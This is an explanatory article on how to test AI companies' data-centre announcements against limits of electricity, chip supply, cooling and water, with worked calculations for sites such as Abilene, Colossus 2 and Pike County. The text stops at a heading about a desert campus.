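# Whether energy, heat and chip supply can rule out AI companies' data-centre plans

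## What gigawatts measure and what it means to rule a plan out

An AI data centre is a building, or a group of neighbouring buildings, full of specialised chips that train and run AI models. The companies that build the largest ones describe them by the electricity they need, which is now measured in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts. Some plans cover a single campus. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, for example, should reach about 2.3 GW in 2028 according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. Other plans cover what one company will add across all its sites in a year or so. Elon Musk told investors in August 2026 that SpaceX, which builds AI data centres as well as rockets, had a "tentative target" of 20 GW of power and cooling by the end of 2027,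 according to Fortune's *Elon Musk says SpaceX data centers will crush competitors* (2026). A decade-long plan sets a total for its final year before anyone has chosen most of the sites. OpenAI's Stargate programme, which Epoch AI's *AI energy use* projects at more than 9 GW by 2029, is a shorter plan of this type. There are also plans for data centres in space. *To Boldly Go* (2026), by Nishball, Myana and Holbrook, quotes Musk predicting "a few hundred gigawatts per year of AI in space" in about five years.

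Forecasts of AI progress depend partly on whether data-centre plans can succeed. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists an energy bottleneck as one reason AI progress could slow or level off before 2030. Critics often go further and call a particular plan impossible. To judge that claim, readers need to know what the plan's gigawatts refer to and what kind of impossibility the critic means.

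### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which a machine uses energy, and energy is that rate multiplied by time. A site that draws 1 GW for all 8,760 hours of a year uses 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). Dividing a year's energy in TWh by 8.76 therefore gives the average power in GW. American power stations generated 4,429 TWh in 2025, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Electricity generation, capacity, and sales in the United States*. That is an average of about 506 GW. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts the average American household's use at about 29 kilowatt-hours a day. That is an average of 1.2 kilowatts, so 1 GW would supply about 830,000 homes.

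"Gigawatts per year" describes how fast a company builds, though it can be mistaken for an amount of energy. A company that launches or installs 100 GW per year adds equipment that can draw another 100 GW each year. After five years, if nothing had worn out, that equipment could draw 500 GW, about as much power as the United States now generates on average.

### Chips, computers and whole sites

*IT power* is the power that a data centre's computers draw. *Facility power* is the power that the whole site draws, including cooling and the losses in converting current. Facility power divided by IT power is the *power usage effectiveness*, or PUE. A PUE of 1.0 would mean that the computers drew all of the site's power.

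Epoch AI has calculated how much power a data centre of Nvidia GB200 systems needs at full load. For a chip rated at 1,000 watts, the server around it, with its ordinary processors and internal links, multiplies the draw by 1.53. Network switches and management machines multiply it again by 1.14, which brings IT power to about 1,740 watts. With a PUE of 1.4, the site has to supply about 2,440 watts, of which the AI chip accounts for only about 41%.

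An announced gigawatt can therefore mean either IT power or facility power. If a company means IT power, the site will need 1.2 GW on the ratio that Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes for cloud giants such as Google and Amazon, or 1.4 GW on the ratio it assumes for most others. If the company means facility power, the computers get 0.83 GW or 0.71 GW. These ratios are for peak capacity, which determines how large a substation the site needs. Estimating a year's electricity use requires the average PUE over the year, which is what operators normally publish. The average tends to be a little lower than the peak ratio because cooling uses the most power on hot days; Google averaged 1.09 across its data centres in 2025.

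*Nameplate capacity*, the maximum that equipment is rated to draw or deliver, causes more confusion than PUE. In its filing for a stock-market listing, SpaceX gives its "nameplate compute draw" as 1 GW in March 2026. It defines this as the number of GPUs (the most common type of AI chip) installed, multiplied by the full power draw of each, and warns that the figure does not represent actual consumption, according to the news report *Musk: SpaceX Is Actively Seeking More AI Compute Customers* (2026). Under that definition, a chip counts as soon as it is installed, even if the site cannot yet power or cool it.

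Even a finished site seldom runs at full capacity. Epoch AI estimates that average consumption is 60–80% of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) estimate that data centres use about half of the connection capacity they request from utilities, though they acknowledge that the evidence for this figure is thin. They forecast that all American data centres, not only those for AI, will use 649 TWh in 2030. Spread over the 8,760 hours in a year, that is an average draw of 74 GW. If data centres use half of the capacity they request, this corresponds to 148 GW of grid connections, so a headline could correctly report either figure for the same forecast.

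A gigawatt is also a poor measure of computing. OpenAI has disclosed its computing capacity in gigawatts, with 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 and 0.6 GW a year later, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. But the energy efficiency of AI hardware has been improving by roughly 40% a year, so a gigawatt of new chips does about twice the work of a gigawatt of chips two years older. To compare computing directly, Epoch AI converts every chip into *H100 equivalents*, named after the Nvidia chip that was most widely used in 2023 and 2024. It divides the chip's peak rate of arithmetic on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts a million of them as 2.3 million H100 equivalents. These figures are based on the chips' specifications,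 and real performance can differ.

Which site is the largest depends on the measure. Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves the AI company Anthropic, has more IT power than SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1,037 megawatts (MW, thousandths of a gigawatt) against 946. But Colossus 2 has more computing capacity, at 1.11 million H100 equivalents against 818,000, which is about one and a half times as much per megawatt.

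### The present scale

The table compares AI's capacity with some familiar demands. The last column shows whether each figure is an average, a peak or a capacity, since these are different measures. The last two rows come from the U.S. Energy Information Administration and the others from Epoch AI.

| Quantity | GW | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| City of San Diego | 0.8 | Average demand |
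| New Carlisle, largest AI site, November 2026 | 1.04 | IT power capacity |
| New York City | 11 | Peak demand |
| 96 large AI sites, November 2026 | 19.6 | Facility power capacity |
| All AI chips sold by the end of 2025, worldwide | about 30 | Facility power at full load |
| New York State | 31 | Peak demand |
| United States, 2025 | 506 | Average generation |
| United States, end of 2025 | 1,281 | Generating capacity |

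Epoch AI reached the 30 GW by counting the chips the five largest makers had sold, multiplying by each chip's rated power, and multiplying again by 2.5 to account for everything else on the site. The result is the power those chips would need if they all ran at full load at the same time. Some were probably not yet installed. The Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre operations, projected that generative AI would actually be using 5 GW of IT power on the same date.

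Different units explain part of that gap. Dividing 30 GW by a PUE of 1.4 gives about 21 GW of IT power. At 70% of capacity, that equipment would draw about 15 GW, still three times Uptime's figure. Uptime's figure was a projection and covered only generative AI, which may or may not explain the rest of the gap. The 30 GW figure is better for testing a plan, because companies state their plans as capacity and have to build for full load.

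Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so New Carlisle's capacity is probably between 0.74 and 1.45 GW. The evidence supports nothing more precise than "about 1 GW". The record has been doubling about every ten months.

Musk's 20 GW equals two-thirds of the AI capacity that the whole world had bought by the end of 2025, but only about 4% of average American electricity generation. Objections to the plan will therefore concern how fast SpaceX can obtain chips, cooling and power connections more than how much electricity a country can produce.

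### The binding constraint

A working data centre needs electricity, cooling, chips and a building. A surplus of one cannot make up for a lack of another, so the scarcest input, called the *binding constraint*, limits how much capacity can run. If a developer has buildings for 9 GW, chips for 12 GW and electricity for 8 GW, it can run only 8 GW, and adding more buildings would not increase that.

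Two of those numbers are close to real ones. *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, identifies more than 9 GW of coming SpaceX data-centre capacity and a little over 8 GW of power to run it. By that count, power is the limit. If SpaceX found another 2 GW of power, the buildings would become the limit, at 9 GW. But the count covers only what SemiAnalysis had located by early November 2026, and the article adds that SpaceX builds so fast that it often finds the power during construction. The shortfall in the count is therefore weaker evidence than an actual shortage of power would be.

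Shortages can also differ in scale. Smith and colleagues report that the supply of dies, the pieces of silicon at the heart of each chip, limits the market for AI chips. Ostrovsky writes that AI companies have run short of connection points to the grid. Both can be true, because dies can limit how much AI computing the world adds in a year while a grid connection limits a single campus. Chips that the campus cannot power will go to another one. Anyone who says that a shortage rules out a plan has to say whether the shortage is local or worldwide.

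### Four strengths of "impossible"

In the strongest sense, ruling a plan out means showing that it contradicts physical law. Suppose a company announces a data centre that draws 1 GW day and night from one square kilometre of solar panels and nothing else. Full sunlight delivers about one kilowatt to each square metre of ground, so the field receives about 1 GW at noon and none at midnight. Even with perfect panels and free batteries, its average output would be less than 1 GW. More time to build would not help. A much larger field might work, but that would be a different plan.

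A critic may instead mean that the plan needs more of some input than the world can make by the date. For example, a company might promise to switch on 200 GW of AI computers next year, when all the world's chip factories can make enough for only 50 GW. Running 200 GW is physically possible, and more factories could supply the chips later. Ruling the plan out on these grounds is still a strong verdict, because changing the site or supplier would not fix the shortage in time, and neither would spending more money once the factories are full. The verdict would not apply to a company that wanted 30 of the 50 GW, because outbidding nearly everyone else for the chips would be difficult but possible.

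Other objections apply only to a particular site. Suppose a developer promises a 2 GW campus in twelve months, but the county's only power line carries 300 MW, the utility needs four years to build another, and the developer has ordered no generators of its own. The campus will not open on time. But the world may still have plenty of transformers and turbines, and the developer's parent company might reach its total for the year by building elsewhere.

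The weakest verdict is that a plan is possible but unlikely. Suppose another developer has the land, the chips and a grid connection, and promises to finish in a year, but only one of twenty comparable projects finished that fast. That record justifies odds of perhaps 5%, but it doesn't show that the plan is impossible.

A quick way to tell which verdict an objection supports is to change the plan's terms. If the deadline were extended by fifty years, only an objection based on physical law would be certain to hold. If the deadline stayed the same but the company could build anywhere, a worldwide shortage would still rule the plan out, but a problem with one county's power line would not.

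Most published claims that a plan is impossible are about supply, sites or odds, because company announcements seldom include anything that would break a law of physics. They give an amount of power and a date. Ten gigawatts is about 2% of average American generation, and no law of nature stops a company from using that much, so critics are disputing whether it can do so by the announced date.

Knuhtsen and colleagues say that many people called SpaceX's plan for 10 GW in 2027 impossible when SemiAnalysis first defended it. Two months later they counted 3.6 GW under construction, and SpaceX had raised its own estimate to about 13 GW. The critics may still be right, since those sites are unfinished and the deadline is a year away. But their objection was about pace, so every new building under way is evidence against it, as it would not be if the objection were from physical law. It also matters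 which figure the critics rejected, because someone could reasonably dismiss 20 GW while accepting 10. Fortune reports that Musk, besides the 20 GW target, thought "close to 15 gigawatts" of power and cooling likely even with delays.

### A missed date and a cancelled plan

Showing that a project will miss its completion date does not show that it will never open. Microsoft paused construction on the second phase of its Fairwater campus in Wisconsin in January 2025. Epoch AI took the pause as a sign of delay, not cancellation, and the campus is still the largest planned data centre on its list, with completion in the second quarter of 2028.

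Colossus 2 followed the same pattern. When it opened in January 2026, Musk claimed it had 1 GW, but satellite images reportedly showed enough cooling equipment for only 350 MW. By November, Epoch AI put the site's IT power at about 946 MW, which is 1 GW within the margin of error, so the claim was about ten months early. A ten-month delay would cause a serious error in a forecast of how much computing AI companies will have in 2027. It would hardly affect a plan for the power grid in 2035, but that plan would badly underestimate the load if it assumed that late projects would never be built.

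## Turning an announcement into a power requirement

Testing a plan starts with a specific figure: how much power, measured at what point, and by what date. Companies seldom give all three in one place. These questions usually turn an announcement into something that a reader can test:

1. Whose capacity is it? A developer may build a campus, a cloud company may rent it, and an AI company may use it. All three can announce it.
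2. Do the gigawatts refer to IT power or facility power?
3. Do they describe the first phase or the final size?
4. Which part of the capacity does the date apply to?
5. Has anyone signed a binding contract? "Up to" and "potential" usually indicate an option.
6. Do the same gigawatts appear in another deal?

OpenAI's planned campus in Pike County, Ohio, is "ultimately" to reach as much as 8 GW, according to Hong (2026), in *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*, but only the first 0.8 GW has a date, 2028. The rest depends on new power plants and transmission lines. SB Energy, a developer backed by the Japanese investor SoftBank, will build the campus and lease it to OpenAI, while Nvidia will supply the first phase's chips and guarantee some of the payments. OpenAI, SB Energy and Nvidia can therefore each truthfully announce the same 8 GW. A forecast of power demand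 in 2028 should count the campus only once, at 0.8 GW.

It isn't clear whether the 8 GW is the power for the IT equipment alone or for the whole facility. Hong calls it "computing capacity" and reports plans for about 9.2 GW of gas-fired generation, which is 15% more. If the 8 GW is IT power, the extra generation would cover a PUE of 1.15 and leave nothing spare for breakdowns. If it is facility power, the extra would be a reserve. Until SB Energy or OpenAI specifies which it is, a careful test would try both.

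The gap between phases can last for years after construction starts. Oracle's Larry Ellison said in January 2025 that the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, could grow to as many as 20 buildings. People involved told The Information that the grid operator could supply only eight until new transmission lines were ready. Those eight buildings account for 1.2 GW, so 20 of the same size would need 3 GW.

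### The same gigawatts in several deals

OpenAI's 2025 agreements show how quickly overlapping figures add up. In July it agreed with Oracle to develop 4.5 GW of data-centre capacity, according to OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025). In September OpenAI (2025) announced a letter of intent to deploy at least 10 GW of Nvidia systems. A day later SoftBank (2025) and its partners named five new sites, which brought Stargate to nearly 7 GW. In October OpenAI (2025) announced what it called a definitive agreement for 6 GW of AMD chips. A week later OpenAI (2025) announced 10 GW of chips of its own design, which Broadcom would deploy by the end of 2029.

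The five headline figures add up to 37.5 GW, but this counts Oracle's 4.5 GW twice, because the nearly 7 GW of sites already includes it. The remaining 26 GW, a total that The Next Platform's *Broadcom Goes Wide With AI Systems And Takes On The ODMs* also gives, is for chips, which have to be installed in buildings. OpenAI said that Broadcom's racks would go into its own facilities and its partners' data centres. A gigawatt of those racks installed in a Stargate building uses power that is already included in the figure for sites.

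OpenAI had therefore tied a power requirement of about 7 GW to actual sites. The Information reported a JPMorgan Chase estimate that all American firms together struck deals for 9 GW of AI data centres that year. OpenAI would need many more sites to hold 26 GW of chips at once. It may never need to house them all at the same time, because the chip deals run for several years and newer chips can replace older ones in the same building.

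Overlap between companies' figures is harder to see when they buy chips through intermediaries. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors in December 2025 that OpenAI still obtained its Nvidia chips through cloud companies such as Microsoft and Oracle (Roytburg, 2025, *Nvidia CFO admits the $100 billion OpenAI megadeal ‘still’ isn't signed*). The same chip could therefore be counted in Nvidia's sales, Oracle's capacity and OpenAI's total.

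The deals also differed in how binding they were. Kress said that Nvidia and OpenAI had not completed a definitive agreement for the 10 GW. Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in February 2026 that the attached $100 billion investment "was never a commitment". The companies never finalised that agreement, and Nvidia chose to invest $30 billion instead, according to ITdaily's *Nvidia won’t invest $100 billion in OpenAI after all*. AMD's firmer deal gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares in stages as its purchases rose towards 6 GW. Site totals can also include optional capacity. Oracle (2025) reached "over 5.5 gigawatts" for its OpenAI sites by including a "potential" 600 MW expansion near Abilene.

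Spending plans give a rough check on such totals. Nvidia puts the full cost of a gigawatt at $50–60 billion, so the $1.4 trillion that OpenAI once planned to spend on computing would have paid for 23–28 GW. According to Futurism, OpenAI now tells investors that it is aiming to spend about $600 billion by 2030, which would pay for 10–12 GW. The check is rough because OpenAI rents much of its computing, and rent is not the same as construction cost. Still, a reader who used the 37.5 GW figure would be testing a plan about three times as large as OpenAI now expects to pay for.

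### Power and cooling against installed chips

SpaceX has announced separate figures for its power and cooling equipment and its installed chips at the end of 2027. Musk's target for power and cooling is 20 GW, though he expects close to 15 GW. He put installed chips at "closer to 10 GW than 5 GW", according to New Project Media's *Musk says SpaceX targeting 20 GW of AI power and cooling infrastructure*. SpaceX intends this gap because chips cost much more than the equipment around them, and it would rather leave cooling equipment idle than chips.

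The two figures need separate tests because turbines, grid connections and cooling equipment have to support 15–20 GW, while Nvidia has to supply chips for roughly 7.5–10 GW. Musk did not promise that Nvidia would supply SpaceX with 20 GW of chips, so an objection that it cannot make them in time would not apply to his plan.

SpaceX's installed figure probably includes each chip's share of its server's power. This nameplate figure, which counts every GPU at its full power draw, stood at 1.4 GW in mid-2026. If it covered the chips alone, the sites would need about 3.4 GW by Epoch AI's ratios. But Colossus 2 had about 946 MW of IT power as late as November, and *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a paper by Epoch AI and the electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, lists the older Colossus site at 300 MW. If the figure does include server power, 7.5–10 GW of installed chips would need 9–14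 GW of facility power at a PUE of 1.2–1.4, which is within the 15 GW that Musk expects.

### From chips to watts

When a company gives a number of chips, the calculation starts with one chip's power rating and adds everything that the chip needs around it:

facility power = number of chips × IT power per chip × PUE × reserve margin

IT power per chip covers the chip and its share of the server and network. The reserve margin is spare capacity for surprises.

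An H100 chip is rated at 700 watts. Nvidia's common server holds eight of them and is rated at 10.2 kW, or 1,275 watts per chip, because it also contains ordinary processors, fans and networking equipment. EPRI estimates that the shared equipment in a large cluster raises this to about 1,500 watts per chip. At that rate, 100,000 H100s need 150 MW, which matches the peak capacity of the original Colossus site when it held that many.

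But servers rarely reach their power ratings. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which an eight-H100 server peaked at 8.4 kW while training AI models, 18% below its rating. An engineer who sized a site by the ratings would buy generator and transformer capacity that the computers would never use.

*Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) uses measured server power to model a site that only trains AI models. Each eight-chip server draws at most 8.5 kW and on average 7.3 kW. A site with 100,000 H100s has 12,500 of these servers, so its maximum IT power is 106 MW. The paper multiplies this by a PUE that the site would exceed in only 1% of the year's hours, typically the hottest ones, and then adds a 5% reserve. The design load is about 131 MW, or 1,310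 watts per chip, which implies a PUE of about 1.17.

Developers size the site for its maximum power draw because the chips in a training run work in step. A single server's draw can change by thousands of watts within milliseconds, and all the servers change together, so their peaks don't average out as those of a million households would.

Newkirk and colleagues put average draw during training at 70–80% of the manufacturer's rating. Their own server averaged 7.3 kW, which is 72% of its 10.2 kW rating but 86% of the 8.5 kW maximum they used to calculate the design load. Because that maximum is already below the rating, taking 70–80% of the 131 MW design load would subtract the difference between the two twice. A better estimate of the site's average draw uses the server's average draw. At 7.3 kW each, 12,500 servers draw 91 MW, and an average PUE of 1.1 brings the site to about 100 MW.

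A site that mostly runs finished models for users (inference) has more spare power than one that trains them. Vercellino and colleagues cite a study of cloud data centres in which training left about 3% of the available power unused at its peaks, while inference left about 21%. That study's researchers estimated that software that briefly slows the chips at busy moments would let an operator run about 30% more inference servers on the same power supply. Two companies with equal power could therefore own quite different numbers of chips.

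The same steps work for the B200, a chip from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed the H100. EPRI rates the B200 at 1,000 watts. By Epoch AI's ratios, that means about 1,740 watts of IT power per chip, so 100,000 chips need 174 MW before cooling. Applying the PUE of 1.17 and the 5% reserve from the H100 example gives about 214 MW. If Blackwell servers also peak at 83% of their rating, as the H100 servers in Newkirk's model do, the requirement falls to about 179 MW. At full rated power, with Epoch AI's more cautious PUE of 1.4 and no separate reserve, it is 244 MW.

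Announced sites allow a check on these figures. Value the Markets' *OpenAI and Oracle show off Stargate AI data center in Texas* reports that each building at Abilene holds about 60,000 Blackwell chips. If the eight buildings share 1.2 GW equally, each gets 150 MW, or 2,500 watts per chip, compared with the 2,440 watts that Epoch AI's ratios give. OpenAI's figure of more than 2 million chips for more than 5 GW also comes to roughly 2,500 watts per chip. EPRI, however, lists 400,000 chips for Abilene's 1.2 GW, or 3,000 watts each. A modestly higher chip rating would explain the difference, since a chip rated at 1,200 watts would need about 2,930 watts by Epoch AI's ratios.

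Epoch AI's shortcut is to multiply the chips' combined rating by 2.5, because GPUs take about 40% of an AI data centre's power. This works less well for efficient sites. The 100,000 H100s have a combined rating of 70 MW, so the shortcut gives 175 MW, a third more than the design load Newkirk and colleagues calculated.

### From a computing target to watts

Some plans specify an amount of computing but not the power it requires. To estimate the power for a training run, the reader first has to work out how many chips would finish it in the time available. xAI, Musk's AI company, trained its Grok 3 model with roughly 4 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations over perhaps 120 days, according to EPRI. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations per second on the 16-bit numbers common in training, and large runs achieve 30–40% of that rate. At 35%, one chip completes about 3.6 × 10²¹ operations in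 120 days, so the run needs about 111,000 chips. At 1,500 watts each, they would draw 167 MW, about 10% more than the site's actual 150 MW.

If a company states its target in H100 equivalents, the reader needs to know how much power the chips it will buy use per H100 equivalent. Colossus 2 uses about 850 watts of IT power for each. If efficiency keeps improving by 40% a year, that figure will fall to about 435 watts in two years. A company adding 10 million H100 equivalents then would need 4.3 GW of IT power, or 5.2–6.1 GW for the whole site at a PUE of 1.2–1.4.

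The 40% rate comes from only nine widely used AI chips. EPRI notes that a broader set of 47 GPUs improved by 26% a year. The step from the H100 to the B200 was close to that slower rate. At 26% a year, the same company would need 6.4–7.5 GW. If it filled the site with today's chips, it would need more than 10 GW.

Converting power into computing is no more precise. OpenAI had 1.9 GW of computing capacity in 2025, according to Futurism's *Bragging Rights*, and Epoch AI estimates that it was using 1.74 million H100 equivalents at the end of that year. That is about 1,090 watts per H100 equivalent, which is plausible for a mixture of old and new chips. But Epoch AI's 90% range runs from 1.25 to 2.19 million, and the top is about 1.75 times the bottom, so outsiders remain uncertain about a company's computing even when it discloses its power.

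### The largest training runs in 2030

EPRI and Epoch AI used the same reasoning to project how much power the largest single training run will need. The requirement rises with the amount of computing and falls with more efficient chips and longer runs, which spread the work over more days. The yearly growth factor for power is therefore the factor for computing divided by the factors for efficiency and duration. At approximate historical rates, computing grows by a factor of 4 each year, efficiency by 1.4 and duration by 1.26, so power would grow by a factor of 4 ÷ (1.4 × 1.26), or 2.27.

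The projection to 2030 assumed that training computation would grow 4.2-fold a year, with a range of 3.6 to 4.9. It assumed that efficiency would improve by 33–52% a year, where the upper figure includes a one-time doubling as developers switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic. Training runs were expected to lengthen by only 10–20% a year, because they already last about 100 days and a developer that waits much longer risks finishing behind its competitors. Thousands of random combinations drawn from these ranges gave a median growth in power of 2.6 times a year, with 80% of the results between 2.2 and 2.9.

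Over five years, that modest range of growth rates compounds into a wide range of power requirements. The historical trend stood at about 80 MW at the start of 2025. Growing 2.2 times a year would bring it to 4 GW after five years, and growing 2.9 times a year would bring it to 16 GW, which is the range Epoch AI published. Starting instead from the 150 MW that Grok 3 had already used would nearly double both figures.

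The least secure assumption is that computing would keep growing at the same pace even if runs stopped getting longer. EPRI acknowledges that developers might build larger clusters to compensate, but might also accept slower growth. If power continued to grow at its historical rate of 2.2 times a year, the result would be at the low end, around 4 GW. The projection also describes what developers would want without modelling whether anyone could supply the power, and it treats 10 GW runs by 2030 as doubtful. A 4 GW run would not necessarily need a 4 GW campus, since Google has already trained models across several data centres.

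The same paper projected that AI data centres worldwide would need more than 100 GW in 2030, assuming 10 GW in 2025 and growth of 60–70% a year. That starting figure now looks low. Epoch AI later counted the chips sold and arrived at about 30 GW by the end of 2025. The two figures use different methods, but a year's growth at 70% would have raised 10 GW to only 17 GW.

### How far the answer can be wrong

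The table shows how much each uncertainty could change the result. The first four rows vary one factor at a time in the calculation for 100,000 Blackwell chips, and the fifth sets all four to their lowest or highest values together. Even in that unlikely case, the highest result is less than twice the lowest. Misreading the announcement can cause a much larger error, so it makes sense to settle the questions about phases and overlapping deals before refining the PUE.

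| Source of error | Plausible range | Highest answer divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Chip rating | 1,000–1,200 watts | 1.2 |
| Peak draw as a share of the server's rating | 83–100% | 1.2 |
| PUE at peak | 1.1–1.4 | 1.3 |
| Reserve margin | 0–5% | 1.05 |
| All four together | 160–308 MW | 1.9 |
| Efficiency growth over two years, for a computing target | 26–40% a year | 1.2 |
| IT power mistaken for facility power | PUE of 1.2–1.4 | 1.2–1.4 |
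| Chip deals added to site deals (OpenAI, 2025) | 7–37.5 GW | 5.4 |
| Final size mistaken for first phase (Pike County) | 0.8–8 GW | 10 |

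## Heat limits for data centres on the ground

Computers store almost none of the energy they draw, so a campus that draws 1 GW has to get rid of 1 GW of heat. AlShaikh Saleh, Chawla and colleagues (2026) say in *A Physics-Aware Framework for Short-Term GPU Power Forecasting of AI Data Centers* that nearly 99% of the electricity a GPU uses turns into heat. Most of the rest, such as the energy in signals between servers, becomes heat elsewhere on the site. Thermodynamics would rule out a data centre on the ground if its surroundings could not absorb that heat, or could absorb it only at temperatures that would destroy the chips.

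### From the chip to the outdoor air

Heat flows without help from hotter things to colder ones, at a rate proportional to the temperature difference. Suppose a chip gives off 1,000 watts and must be 0.03 °C hotter than its coolant for each watt it sheds. It will run 30 °C hotter than the coolant. With coolant at 45 °C, the chip will be at 75 °C, below the limit of 80–90 °C that AlShaikh Saleh and colleagues cite for an older Nvidia GPU. If the outdoor air can keep the coolant at 45 °C, the chip needs no refrigeration.

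In the most common form of liquid cooling, pumps push water through metal plates that sit on the chips. For each degree of warming, water carries about 3,500 times as much heat as the same volume of air. Developers need this capacity because a single cabinet of AI servers may soon draw 130 kW, and projections of 500–600 kW are common, according to Zhang, Masanet and Wang (2026), in *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling*. If the water warms by 10 °C as it passes through, a 1 GW site has to pump about 24 tonnes per second. The loop is closed, so it consumes almost no water. The amount of water and electricity the cooling uses depends on how the site releases the heat outdoors.

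A dry cooler is a large radiator with fans. It uses no water, but it cannot bring the coolant loop below the outdoor air temperature, and in practice the loop stays about 5 °C above it.

A cooling tower sprays water over the pipes, and the water removes heat as it evaporates. The tower can't cool below the wet-bulb temperature, which is the reading on a thermometer when a wet cloth covers its bulb and air blows past. Water evaporates quickly into dry air, so desert air at 45 °C and 10% relative humidity has a wet-bulb temperature of only about 21 °C, compared with about 30 °C for tropical air at 35 °C and 70% humidity. A tower that gets within 5 °C of the wet-bulb temperature could therefore supply cooler water in the desert than in the tropics, even though the desert air is 10 °C hotter.

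A chiller works like a refrigerator. It can make the loop colder than the air around it, but moving heat from cold to hot takes work. The second law of thermodynamics sets the minimum, known as the Carnot limit:

minimum electricity = heat removed × (T<sub>hot</sub> − T<sub>cold</sub>) ÷ T<sub>cold</sub>

Both temperatures are in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273). To supply water at 20 °C while releasing heat at 50 °C, a perfect chiller would need electricity equal to 10% of the heat it removed. Real chillers need roughly twice that. So a site that can pay for perhaps a fifth more electricity can keep its chips cool even in the hottest weather on Earth.

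### Why warm water helps

A data centre doesn't need to run chillers when a dry cooler or cooling tower can supply water cool enough for its chips. Zhang and colleagues modelled liquid cooling with a typical year's weather in 57 cities across 19 climate zones to find the lowest supply temperature at which chillers could stay off for at least 99.5% of the year. That temperature was 33 °C in every climate zone with evaporative cooling, and 49 °C with dry coolers. When they tested the cities individually, only Abu Dhabi needed a higher temperature, by one degree for each type of cooling.

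Operators now typically supply water at about 30 °C. Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell, accept water at up to 45 °C. At that temperature, dry coolers alone would meet the 99.5% standard on 77% of the world's land. One supplier of cooling plates claims its plates work with water at 53 °C.

The gain is smaller than those temperatures suggest. In measurements at coolant temperatures of 24, 39 and 47 °C, a GPU server's power rose by about 0.28% per degree, because warmer transistors leak more current. At that rate, a site running at 45 °C would use about 7% more server power than one at 20 °C. The extra counts as IT power, so the site's PUE can improve while its electricity bill rises. Zhang and colleagues found that total energy use with cooling towers was lowest at 21 °C in San Francisco and at 31 °C in Hong Kong. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026)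 reports that about a fifth or more of the heat in liquid-cooled AI cabinets still leaves through the air. Servers need that air to be cooler than 45 °C.

Even so, climate has a modest effect on annual PUE. The model, which assumes very efficient power equipment, gives PUEs of 1.07–1.19 for dry coolers and 1.07–1.18 for towers across all its climates and coolant temperatures. PUE varies more between actual operators. For 2024, Han and colleagues list PUEs of 1.08–1.16 for five very large technology companies and 1.23–1.46 for seven firms that rent out data-centre space. A critic who assumes a high PUE because a site is in a desert is probably giving too much weight to climate relative to the operator.

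These are yearly averages, though, and a standard of 99.5% leaves out 44 hours a year, usually the hottest, when the grid is also under most strain. During those hours, the operator has to run chillers, spray water or slow the chips. Even switching everything off for 44 hours would reduce the year's computing by only 0.5%, so a developer short of power or water might reasonably choose to slow the chips.

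### How much water evaporation takes

Evaporating a kilogram of water at about 30 °C absorbs 2.43 megajoules, so removing a kilowatt-hour of heat (3.6 megajoules) this way takes about 1.5 litres. A site that gives off 1 GW of heat produces 24 million kilowatt-hours a day and would evaporate about 35 million litres. Minerals build up in the remaining water, so the operator also has to drain some of it. If the minerals reach nine times their original concentration, as Zhang and colleagues assume, draining adds one-eighth, for a total of 40 million litres a day.

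The upper bound of 1.5 litres covers only the water that carries away the computers' own heat. Total water use can be higher because chillers add heat and, in hot, dry places, some of the water cools the air that blows through the tower. The modelled annual average reached 2.63 litres per kilowatt-hour in the least favourable combination of climate and coolant temperature.

Planning figures can be higher still. Han and colleagues estimate that 100 MW of evaporatively cooled computers generally needs a peak-day water allocation of 2–9.5 million litres, and potentially more than 19 million in hot climates. By the calculation above, the heat from 100 MW would evaporate 3.6 million litres a day, so most of a 19-million-litre allocation must cover hot intake air, drainage and spare capacity.

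Most companies use much less over a year, because their sites use evaporation to remove only part of the heat or use it only part of the time. The twelve companies that Han and colleagues list averaged between 0.06 and 1.36 litres of water per kilowatt-hour of IT energy. One used 0.14 litres with a PUE of 1.08, while another used 1.13 litres with a PUE of 1.09. Their sites have different climates, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it shows that a company can use little water without a high average PUE.

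The two papers seem to disagree about how much extra electricity dry cooling uses, but one gives a figure for the summer peak and the other for the whole year. Han and colleagues quote a company's statement that evaporative cooling at its Louisiana sites cuts electricity demand by 25–35% at the summer peak. In Zhang's model, dry coolers had a lower annual PUE than cooling towers in 76% of the combinations of climate and coolant temperature. But that model includes coolant as warm as 50 °C and keeps the towers' spray pumps running whenever the air is above freezing. Even if dry cooling uses little extra electricity over a year, it can add a lot to peak demand on an August afternoon, which determines how large a power connection the site needs.

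Spraying water only on hot days reduces a data centre's overall water use, but the site still needs a large supply on those days. In the model, starting to spray at an outdoor temperature of 30 °C instead of 1 °C reduced median water use from 1.2 litres per kilowatt-hour to 0.03. Han and colleagues find that a data centre's peak daily use is often six times its average and sometimes more than ten times. A water utility has to build pipes and treatment plants for the peak, so a low annual figure in a company's announcement is weak evidence that the town can supply the site.

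### A 5 GW campus in a desert

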